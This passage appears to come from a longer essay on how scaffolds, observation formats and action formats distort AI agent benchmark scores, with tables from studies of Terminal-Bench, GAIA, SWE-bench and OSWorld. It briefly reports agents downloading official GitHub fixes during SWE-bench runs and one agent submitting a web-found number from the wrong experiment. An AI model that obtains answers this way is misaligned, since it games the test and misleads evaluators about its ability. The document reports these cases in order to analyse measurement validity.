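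Selection rates would have differed between groups by similar amounts with the games and the conventional tests. Landers and colleagues also found no differential prediction, meaning that people with the same score went on to do about equally well regardless of group. If the games' controls had held back one group, its members should later have done better than their scores predicted. This result is reassuring, but game scores correlated only .16 with grades, and a test of differential prediction can easily miss a moderate penalty when the scores predict so little.

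Applicants' opinions of a game are a poor substitute for such checks. In *Can we playfully measure cognitive ability*, scores on a hiring game correlated .51 with scores on a paper test, and people with more gaming experience viewed the game more favourably. They may have liked it because they did well or because they like games.

Very simple games may avoid much of the problem. In *Evaluating planning through play*, Cunningham, Bavelier and Green argue that short online games typically require no previous gaming experience. They found that four planning games correlated with one another more strongly than conventional planning tests had. The games may measure planning more consistently, but their scores could also correlate because gamers find them all easier. Only 4 of the 67 students counted as regular players of action games, so the sample was poorly suited to studying heavy players.

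### Differential item functioning

Testers can also check individual questions or levels for interface problems. An item shows differential item functioning when equally able people from two groups have different chances of getting it right. To look for this, testers match people on ability, usually by their score on the rest of the test, and then compare how the groups did on that item.

Suppose a map-reading game has 20 levels. In level 7, players have to turn the camera while moving, and in level 12 they only tap a place on a map. The invented figures below show the percentage of frequent and infrequent players who pass each level.

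| Score on the other levels | Level 12, frequent | Level 12, infrequent | Level 7, frequent | Level 7, infrequent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 30 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Medium | 60 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| High | 90 | 90 | 85 | 70 |
| All players | 66 | 54 | 68 | 44 |

Frequent players pass both levels more often, partly because 40 percent of them have high scores on the rest of the game, compared with 20 percent of infrequent players. On level 12, that explains the entire difference, since frequent and infrequent players with similar scores are equally likely to pass. On level 7, frequent players are 15 percentage points more likely to pass than infrequent players with similar scores, so the level shows differential item functioning.

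Frequent players may also be better at imagining a place from another angle, which is part of map reading and which Level 7 might require. The 15-point difference therefore doesn't prove that the camera control caused it or that the level is unfair. The tester could check the camera's effect by giving the same problem with a fixed camera. If the difference disappears, the camera control probably caused it.

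The method can miss a bias that affects every level, which matters a great deal for games. If every level uses the same awkward camera, infrequent players lose points on all of them, including the levels the tester uses to match players. An infrequent player who reads maps well but struggles with the camera is then matched with a frequent player who reads maps less well. The two may have about the same chance of passing any given level, so no level appears biased, even though the game as a whole underestimates the infrequent player's map reading.

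## The same AI model in different scaffolds

Comparisons of gamers with other people can't easily separate ability from skill with the controls. With AI, researchers can run one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds and attribute any score difference that persists across repeated runs to the scaffolds. In such experiments, some models score more than 25 percentage points higher in one scaffold than in another, while others score about the same in all of them. Some reported differences are due to chance, because a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

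### Main effects and interactions

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four general-purpose scaffolds. The table shows the percentage of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks that two of the models solved in two of the scaffolds, OpenHands and PI.

| Model | OpenHands | PI | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 30.2 | 43.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 60.3 | 54.8 |
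| Average | 53.2 | 45.2 | 49.2 |

The main effect of the scaffold is the difference between the column averages, 8 points in favour of OpenHands. The main effect of the model is the difference between the row averages, 11 points in favour of GPT. There is also an interaction, meaning that the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. Moving from OpenHands to PI lowered Claude's score by 27 points and raised GPT's by 11. Without an interaction, both scores would have fallen by about 8 points.

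A main effect of the scaffold does not change the models' ranking, just as taking 10 points from every pupil did not change theirs. An interaction, like the unequal penalty, can change which model comes first. It also makes it hard to say how much the scaffold matters in general. In this table, the interaction accounts for about two-thirds of the variance among the four scores, the model's main effect for 22 percent and the scaffold's for 11 percent. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, counts the interaction as part of the scaffold's share, which would raise that share to 78 percent here. Counting it as part of the model's share instead would raise the model's to 89 percent.

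Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck. GPT led in the other three scaffolds. But Claude's score relative to GPT's changed by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, with a margin of error of roughly 24 points, so luck is unlikely to explain all of that change.

The logs show some possible reasons. PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT set its own limits on most of its commands, so it depended less on the scaffold to set them. Another model, Kimi K3, often sent edits with the new text missing. OpenHands stops a run when an agent keeps repeating a failed action, and it stopped 48 of Kimi's runs this way. On one task, much like the girl who could add fractions but couldn't enter them, Kimi had worked out a design but couldn't enter it.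 It sent the same faulty edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

### Five models on GAIA

The questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. Starace pre-registered the experiment, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data.

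In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. In planner-actor-rater, one role plans, another acts, and a third decides whether the answer needs more work. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the 86 harder questions, known as Level 2. The gap is the difference between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds.

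| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap with provider errors counted as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

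A different model comes first with each scaffold: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. A statistical test confirmed that the effect of the scaffold differed between models.

The 28-point gap for Opus depends on how one treats a technical fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its published software couldn't read, which spoiled 314 attempts by Claude models. On Level 2, this affected 96 of Opus's 516 attempts with the two planning scaffolds and none of its attempts with ReAct. Starace prefers to leave the spoiled attempts out, as the first four columns of figures do. But the error occurred when a model tried to open a web address that was no longer in its working text, which is more likely in long attempts at hard questions. Leaving those attempts out may therefore inflate the planning scaffolds' scores, while counting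 them all as wrong understates the scores. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. On the 53 easier questions, known as Level 1, the three Claude models fitted this prediction once faulty attempts were excluded, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, however, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. Results for the two strong models from other companies were mixed, with a fairly large gap for Gemini and a small one for GPT-5.5. One explanation is that a poor scaffold wastes more of a strong model's ability when the questions are hard. Another is that Opus answered over 80 percent of the easier questions correctly in every scaffold, which left little room for a gap on Level 1. Starace's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

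GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 points on Level 1 and 6 on Level 2 may be due to chance. Starace notes that their confidence intervals narrowly exclude zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the gap between the highest and lowest of three scores can never be negative. Judging by the margins of error for pairs of scaffolds, three equally good scaffolds would typically produce a gap of about 4 points for this model.

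A more serious problem is that ReAct gave the model a web browser to operate page by page, while the other two scaffolds gave it a web search tool and a text editor. Agents using ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt on Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 in the other scaffolds, and some of the extra calls may have come from operating the browser. Nearly all of the gap for Opus is between ReAct and the other two scaffolds, so the tools may have caused much of it.

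The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. Scores for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 each differed by at most 5 points between the two. Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor, and both differences are statistically significant. These opposite results are better evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold than the headline figure for Opus.

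Of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level, 15 were missing some attempts, and all 15 involved Claude models. Starace had planned to switch on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it responds, but left it off because the cost was unpredictable. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help less when the model would have planned anyway, so the scaffolds' effects could be smaller in ordinary use.

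Two narrower predictions held up poorly. Planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Planner-then-executor showed no reliable advantage on questions that came with documents, but there were only 16 of these, and two of the models already answered all the harder ones correctly with ReAct.

### Running the same scaffold twice

Researchers need repeated runs to tell how much of a difference between two scaffolds is due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the differences between scaffolds with the variation between repeated runs. They tested seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair faults in real Python projects and hidden tests check the repairs. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode,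 add long instructions and special tools for searching and editing files.

On the 45 hardest tasks, two runs of the same model typically had different outcomes on 13 percent of tasks, whether the runs used the same scaffold or different ones. Runs with different models differed on 26 percent. Individual scaffolds also didn't seem to be consistently better at particular tasks. For two of the models, Liu and Han looked at cases where exactly one scaffold in a pair succeeded on a task in both the first and the second run. The same scaffold succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful scaffold changed between runs in seven.

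A larger set of 445 tasks allowed more precise comparisons. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the data ruled out an average difference of more than about 1 point. For individual models, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were almost certainly smaller than 5 points.

A single run can give a misleading comparison of scaffolds. On the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. On the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

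Some combinations of model and scaffold produced larger effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Thirty-four runs ended this way, and all but one failed. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks. On the larger set, its scores in the two scaffolds differed by less than 2 points.

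These differences are mostly much smaller than those on GAIA. One possible reason is that all three scaffolds give the model a command line, which can do almost anything the special tools can. When Liu and Han removed either the command line or the editing tools from Claude Code, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. Reasoning may matter too. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent but slightly higher in the other two scaffolds, although with only 45 tasks, some of that could be chance.

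Costs varied more than scores for some models. The most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but less than 10 percent more with Claude Opus 5.5. An earlier comparison, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that a model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

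Chance affects small studies more. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a test of three models in the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers. One model's success rate varied by up to 27 points between scaffolds, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold but came last in another. However, each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks. If success on every task were a coin flip, the best and worst of four identical scaffolds would typically differ by that much. Real tasks are less random than coin flips, but the researchers say the noise was about as large as the spread between scaffolds.

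METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared products that AI companies had developed for programmers with simple scaffolds made by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. The products showed no significant advantage. When the results were repeatedly resampled to see how much luck could matter, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5 percent, which favours Triframe but isn't conclusive.

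METR rescored runs in which the scoring software had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Giving Opus four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed the result. The comparison may still be unfair to Codex and Claude Code, because people usually check in while these tools work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, both plain scaffolds, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

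### How much depends on the model

Some researchers calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from models and how much from scaffolds. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scaffold made little difference across more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying chemicals. The scaffold accounted for 1.5 percent of the variance that the study's statistical model could explain, compared with 30.1 percent for the task and its scope and 41.4 percent for reasoning ability. The researchers estimated reasoning ability from separate questions and treat its share as the contribution of the underlying AI model.

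The scaffold's share of the variance depends on which scaffolds and models the researchers chose to compare. This study compared only two scaffolds, ReAct and a similar loop with a more structured way of calling tools. Its three models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the scaffolds were similar and the models differed widely, the scaffold's share was bound to be small. In the tau-bench comparison, by contrast, the scaffold accounted for about 3 percent of all variance and the model for less than 1 percent, though both estimates are very uncertain.

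Other comparisons fall in between. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers eight models and four scaffolds on many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of scaffold effects. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. But Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in that benchmark scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the test software and 73.4 percent with a full one, a gap about twice as large as the difference between scaffolds.

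Franck Ndzomga (2026), whose work Starace summarises, analysed 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made agents' exact scores harder to predict, but their rank order stayed stable.

Rankings can correlate across scaffolds even when some models change places. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, Kimi K3 came fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro last in all four general-purpose scaffolds, and only the top three changed places. The rankings in OpenHands and PI therefore correlate at 0.7, even though Claude fell from first to third. On GAIA's harder questions, Sonnet and Haiku also always came fourth and fifth. Models that range from weak to strong will keep much the same order in most scaffolds, but the order of the two best may still change, which matters to a buyer choosing between them.

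Scaffolds may affect scores less on tests of safety than on tests of ability. Starace also describes a study by David Gringras (2026) with 62,808 observations of six leading models in four set-ups. When the question format stayed the same, the scaffold had only a small effect on measured safety. Some apparent scaffold effects may therefore be effects of question format.

### Published scores on SWE-bench

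Many claims about scaffolds come from published scores instead of experiments. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6 percent in one scaffold to 53.6 percent in another. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores in publicly available scaffolds range only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent. The narrower range could suggest that scaffolds matter less for newer models, as Starace predicted.

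The scores are too poorly matched to support that conclusion. The lowest score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, but where the survey specifies a version for its other entries, it lists the one from October 2024. Without the June score, the range shrinks from 20 points to 4.6, about as narrow as the range for Opus. The Opus scores combine two models and different amounts of reasoning. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 percent with extended reasoning and 74.4 percent with a medium amount, while Opus 4 scored 67.6 percent. Guo and colleagues warn that their table isn't a controlled experiment.

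The survey found much wider ranges on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Among 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Each entry averages five attempts per task, so luck matters less than in the tau-bench comparison. But teams may use different prompts and budgets, and some may have spent months tuning a scaffold for this benchmark. These are gaps between complete systems, and we can't tell from the leaderboard how much of them would remain if every team put in the same effort.

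### Different routes to the same answer

A scaffold can also change how a model works on a task. In CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce results from scientific papers by running the papers' code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of several models on a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks.

An agent can read some answers from a picture of a figure or calculate them from the data. GPT-5.4 used the picture in 1 percent of runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, and in 56 percent of runs in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 used it in 3 percent of runs in Claude Code and 62 percent in CORE-Agent. Answers read from the figure were correct 93 percent of the time when the original code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent turned to the figure after abandoning the code.

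The two scaffolds also led agents to deal with broken code differently. Agents repaired the code directly in 82 percent of runs in Codex CLI and 49 percent in CORE-Agent. Direct repairs succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for rewriting the code from scratch. The difference in success was about the same on the 26 tasks where the logs contained both approaches, which suggests that it is not simply due to agents rewriting code more often on hard tasks.

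With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the 39 tasks in Codex CLI but only 20 in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent and 36 in Claude Code. In one task, CORE-Agent had left broken links to the data, so the input folder was empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment, while Opus 4.6 found the broken links, replaced them and completed the task.

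A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that choosing the best scaffold for each task would have given Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 perfect scores, and take this as a sign that the scaffolds complement one another. But running a single scaffold several times could have a similar effect. If an agent succeeds 82 percent of the time and its failures are random, it will solve more than 99 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts. The logs are better evidence that scaffolds change what a model does.

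### When a scaffold adds capability

A better scaffold can raise a model's score by uncovering ability the model already had or by doing part of the work itself. Uncovering is clearest when the scaffold removes an obstacle without contributing to the solution. When Liu and Han raised the limit on response length in OpenCode, Qwen3.8-27B's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase wasn't quite statistically significant, but any gain from a higher limit comes from the model's own work, because the limit contains no information about how to repair the software.

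A scaffold can hide differences between models by doing the task for them. In ComtradeBench, agents are supposed to download every page of a set of trade records, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the result. *The Double Measurement Confound* found that the benchmark's scaffold did all of this itself. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grading also checked only the form of the submission, so invented records scored as high as correct ones. When the researchers made the models do the work and graded the content of the records, average scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.97 out of 1.

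Removing a scaffold's help can add a difficulty unrelated to what the test measures, though. Llama-3.3-70B gathered about 83 percent of the records when the scaffold wrote the final file, but submitted nothing when it had to write out all the records itself. Its score of 0 in the second case therefore doesn't show that it couldn't cope with failed requests.

Scaffolds that contain expert knowledge can improve one model's performance without improving another's. In *DFT-Agent Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two models tasks in density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of materials. One scaffold had four basic tools, and the other added specialist tools, advice and checks. On calculations of how materials respond to stretching, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 0.18 out of 1 with the first scaffold to 0.40 with the second. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.62 with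 the first and 0.59 with the second.

DeepSeek had repeatedly written code that gave stresses the wrong sign, a mistake Opus didn't make. The specialist scaffold's fixed procedure for these calculations probably prevented the mistake, although the researchers didn't test the scaffold's parts separately. The higher score therefore probably overstates DeepSeek's own knowledge of physics, even though DeepSeek with the scaffold is better at these calculations.

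Access to information can distort scores more than any other help a scaffold provides. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71 percent of runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the official repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off web access. Otherwise, a scaffold with a better search tool could have scored higher by making the answers easier to find.

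Planner-actor-rater is harder to classify. A model writes the plan and judges the answer, and the scaffold supplies no facts about the question. But the scaffold sets when planning and checking happen, and it adds the extra steps. The score is fair evidence that the model can solve a problem when somebody organises its work, but if the claim is that the model plans and checks its work without prompting, the scaffold has supplied part of the skill.

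An experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues suggests a way to investigate such cases. They gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run and measured how many steps the agents needed to improve. One or two were enough to raise the success rate when the task was to predict properties with machine learning, but agents identifying molecules from their spectra improved only when they received almost the whole solution. A model that needs only one step probably had most of the ability already. If it needs nearly all of them, most of the work was done before it started.

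## What an agent sees and how it must act

Scaffolds differ in so many ways that comparing whole scaffolds rarely shows which part caused a difference in scores. Some researchers therefore keep the model and task the same and change only the observation or action format. In experiments from 2026, such changes moved some models' scores by more than 30 percentage points and others' by only 2 or 3. Logs can also help show whether an agent had the wrong plan or just clicked in the wrong place.

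### One task, step by step

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 short web tasks, each of which took a person 4.8 seconds on average. In one task, a page shows three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to show late payments in euros, then click that table's Apply button.

The model first has to read the screen and pick out the middle table, then find the payment status menu and give its position in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen, such as (612, 407). The scaffold clicks there. If the model is off by 30 pixels, the click may open a different menu. If the scaffold shrank the screenshot before sending it and doesn't scale the coordinates back up, nearly every click will miss.

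The agent also has to check what happened, usually by looking at a new screenshot. If the scaffold takes the screenshot before the menu opens, the model may click again and close it. An agent that sets both filters correctly but clicks Apply under Orders also fails, because the software checks only the final state of the page. It gets the same score as an agent that misunderstood the instruction.

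*Tactile* (2026) describes screenshot control as entangling perceiving, choosing a target, moving and checking. Errors compound over a long task, as in the conjunctive model. Guan and colleagues calculate that an agent that gets each of five necessary interactions right 80 percent of the time will complete all five about 33 percent of the time.

### Screenshots and accessibility trees

An accessibility tree is a structured text description of the screen that operating systems and browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive technology. *Spider2-V* (2024) gave agents a shortened version listing each element's type, name, position, size and text. One row described a button for the Chromium browser, 70 pixels wide and 64 high, with its top left corner at (0, 33). A model can calculate from this that the button's center is at (35, 65), without having to find the button in an image.

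Using the accessibility tree instead of screenshots roughly doubled some models' scores on *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu computer. GPT-4o completed 11.4 percent of the tasks with the tree, 5.0 percent with screenshots and 11.2 percent with both. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8 percent with the tree and 5.4 percent with screenshots, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Computer science students who hadn't used the software before completed 72.4 percent. The models failed at least 87 percent of the tasks in every format, so the choice between these formats can't have been their main problem.

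Guan and colleagues compared three formats on tasks that models usually complete. In the first, the model received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and named the element to click. In the second, it received a screenshot with a numbered box around each element, a method called Set-of-Marks, and again named an element. In the third, it received only the screenshot and had to give the coordinates to click. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

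| Model | Accessibility tree | Numbered boxes | Screenshot only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini ranked second of the six models with the tree and last with screenshots alone. The best and worst models were 13 points apart with the tree and 37 points apart without it. Repeated runs on a subset of tasks differed by at most 1.4 points, so chance can't explain the larger effects.

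Moving from the tree to plain screenshots changes both the observation format and the action format. Screenshots with numbered boxes help separate the two effects, because the model loses the tree's text but can still name an element. GPT-5 mini lost only 5 points when the text was removed, and another 30 when the boxes were removed too and it had to give coordinates. Qwen3-VL-235B lost 23 points at the first step and only 4 more at the second. GPT-5 mini apparently struggled mainly to locate elements precisely, and Qwen to work without the text. The separation isn't perfect, since the boxes also show the model which parts of the page it can click.

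Even for one model, the better format depends on which pages the tester chooses. On pages with no clutter, GPT-5.4 completed 86.1 percent of tasks from screenshots alone and 81.6 percent with the tree. With moderate clutter, it completed 72.6 percent from screenshots and 82.3 percent with the tree.

Losing one way to see or act matters less when an agent has another way to do the task. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 three ways to work on OSWorld tasks: code, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. It scored 65.6 percent with all three and 62.8 percent without the tree. Without screenshots and the mouse, it scored 66.1 percent, which differs from the full setup by no more than the normal variation between runs, but it needed 12 percent more steps.

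Models given the same options also chose differently. GPT-5.4 used the tree for 80 percent of its desktop calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard for 94 percent of its calls. A benchmark that allows only one of these formats may therefore suit one developer's models better than another's.

The tree has costs of its own. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that producing it was slow in programs with many elements, such as LibreOffice, and that it could add thousands of tokens to every prompt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

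Agents no longer need the accessibility tree to do well on OSWorld. *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) reports that its agent, using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, scored 86.2 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. The best screenshot-only score in the original *OSWorld* paper was 5.8 percent. Some of the improvement comes from raising the step limit from 15 to 100, and the tasks have changed a little, but these differences can hardly account for most of it.

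### Errors in seeing

Most computer tasks mix seeing with planning and acting. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using questions that a model answers in a single reply, so the results reflect the model and not a scaffold. The 544 questions are easy for most people. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

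*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, the top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, they averaged 85.8 percent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text.

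That 73 percent is a share of the errors, so it doesn't mean that models usually misread pictures. If the same share held for a model that got 97 percent of answers right, the model would make about two visual errors per hundred answers. The share also depends on the mix of questions. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so questions that exposed a weakness shared by those models could make up a large part of the exam.

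*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, classified 8,573 failures from 24 models, attributing 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to missing something the picture only implied, and 5 percent to reasoning. These labels describe where an answer seems to have gone wrong, but a model that misperceived a picture might still have failed if it had seen it correctly. *Lost in Perception* (2026) tested this by giving five models accurate descriptions of the diagrams in physics and geometry problems. The models then solved many of the problems they had failed, but not all of them. The five did not include the leading closed models.

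Some visual tasks remain very hard for AI agents. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes counting the regions in a drawing, GPT-5.5 answered 10.6 percent of 85 questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5 percent, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. Yet a month later, Qwen-CUA completed most OSWorld tasks from screenshots. Buttons and menus usually have printed labels, so an agent can operate many programs without the kind of looking this exam demands.

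### Is reading a screen part of the skill?

If a test is meant to show that an agent can use any program a person can, its score should reflect how well the agent reads the screen visually, because the accessibility tree doesn't always describe a program fully. Wang and colleagues note that custom-drawn graphics may be missing from the tree, and that items in a long list may not appear in it until the program draws them. *Tactile* adds that trees can be out of date or misleading. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers desktop, mobile and web tasks, uses screenshots for its main results because the quality of the trees varies between platforms.

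The tree could also add irrelevant easiness to a test. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) warns that the elements a benchmark asks agents to operate may have better descriptions than the elements around them. An agent could then do well by picking the few items with clear names, and do much worse on ordinary software.

However, people can use computers very well without seeing the screen. A blind accountant with a screen reader may be excellent at spreadsheets. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can reconcile a set of accounts, marks lost to a misplaced click are construct-irrelevant, like marks lost to the fraction box. Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that screenshots and mouse clicks force agents to work like people when the computer offers more direct routes.

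The two sides mostly differ on what a score should mean. For GPT-5 mini, the 48.9 percent score is more useful to a company whose old software has no accessibility tree, while the 83.1 percent score is more useful to one whose web pages are properly labeled for accessibility. The argument for using only screenshots is stronger for benchmarks that claim to measure general computer use, because an agent that depends on the tree will get stuck in some programs. But when a screenshot score is low, evaluators need a second score with the tree to tell whether the agent could have done the task if it had been able to read the page.

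Even when screen reading is part of the skill being tested, the test setup can add irrelevant difficulty. Guan and colleagues used screenshots that didn't show the mouse pointer, and they accessed the GPT models through a general chat service instead of OpenAI's computer-use service. They say their results may therefore underestimate what the models can do.

Testers can also deliberately restrict how an agent works. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) runs an agent on Windows with only a keyboard, and again with the display enlarged so that only part of it is visible. Such restrictions would distort scores in most tests, but they are part of what the test should measure if the agent is meant to help people who work that way.

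### Clicks, code and commands

An agent can also operate a web page through the page's underlying structure instead of a mouse. Guan and colleagues ran their tasks in Browser-Use, a separate scaffold that gives the model a screenshot, the page structure and tools for acting on the page's elements. All six models scored higher than in the other three formats, from 78.8 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 95.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. But Browser-Use also allowed up to 80 actions per task instead of 20, so the action format may not be the reason for the higher scores.

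Browser-Use's advantage over screenshots varied between tasks. On tasks with advanced editors, the six models completed an average of 83.6 percent in Browser-Use and 46.4 percent from screenshots alone. On tasks such as dragging a card to another column, they completed 29.7 percent in Browser-Use and 57.4 percent from screenshots. Browser-Use's tools acted directly on page elements and couldn't reproduce a real drag. Extra actions can't explain the lower Browser-Use score on these tasks.

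With a programming interface, or API, the agent sends requests straight to the software instead of using a page. It can't click the wrong button when marking an invoice as late, but the test also doesn't show whether it could have found the right one.

Published results seldom allow a clean comparison of clicks with APIs. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, Guo and colleagues list scores for GPT-4o from 19.2 to 54.6 percent in different scaffolds, but note that the agents also differed in their prompts, observations and numbers of retries. On OSWorld 2.0, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.2 percent of tasks when it could use code, the accessibility tree and a mouse. The same model's official score, from a loop built around screenshots and clicks, was 31.4 percent. These runs also used different scaffolds, and the gain of about 4 points suggests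 that most of the remaining failures had causes other than the interface.

Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent, with the first experimental evidence that the action format matters. Its developers kept the model fixed and redesigned the interface the model used to inspect, edit and test code. This substantially improved its score on SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes.

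By 2026, strong models seemed to depend much less on special coding tools. In Liu and Han's experiments, models did about as well on average with little more than a command line as they did in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well without Claude Code's editing tools, presumably because it could edit files from the command line.

Edit formats can still matter when an agent has no other way to edit or doesn't think to use one. Kimi K3, for example, failed a task because it repeatedly sent edits without the new text. Editing through a command line avoids this error, though a model can also make mistakes in the commands.

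### Counting errors in the logs

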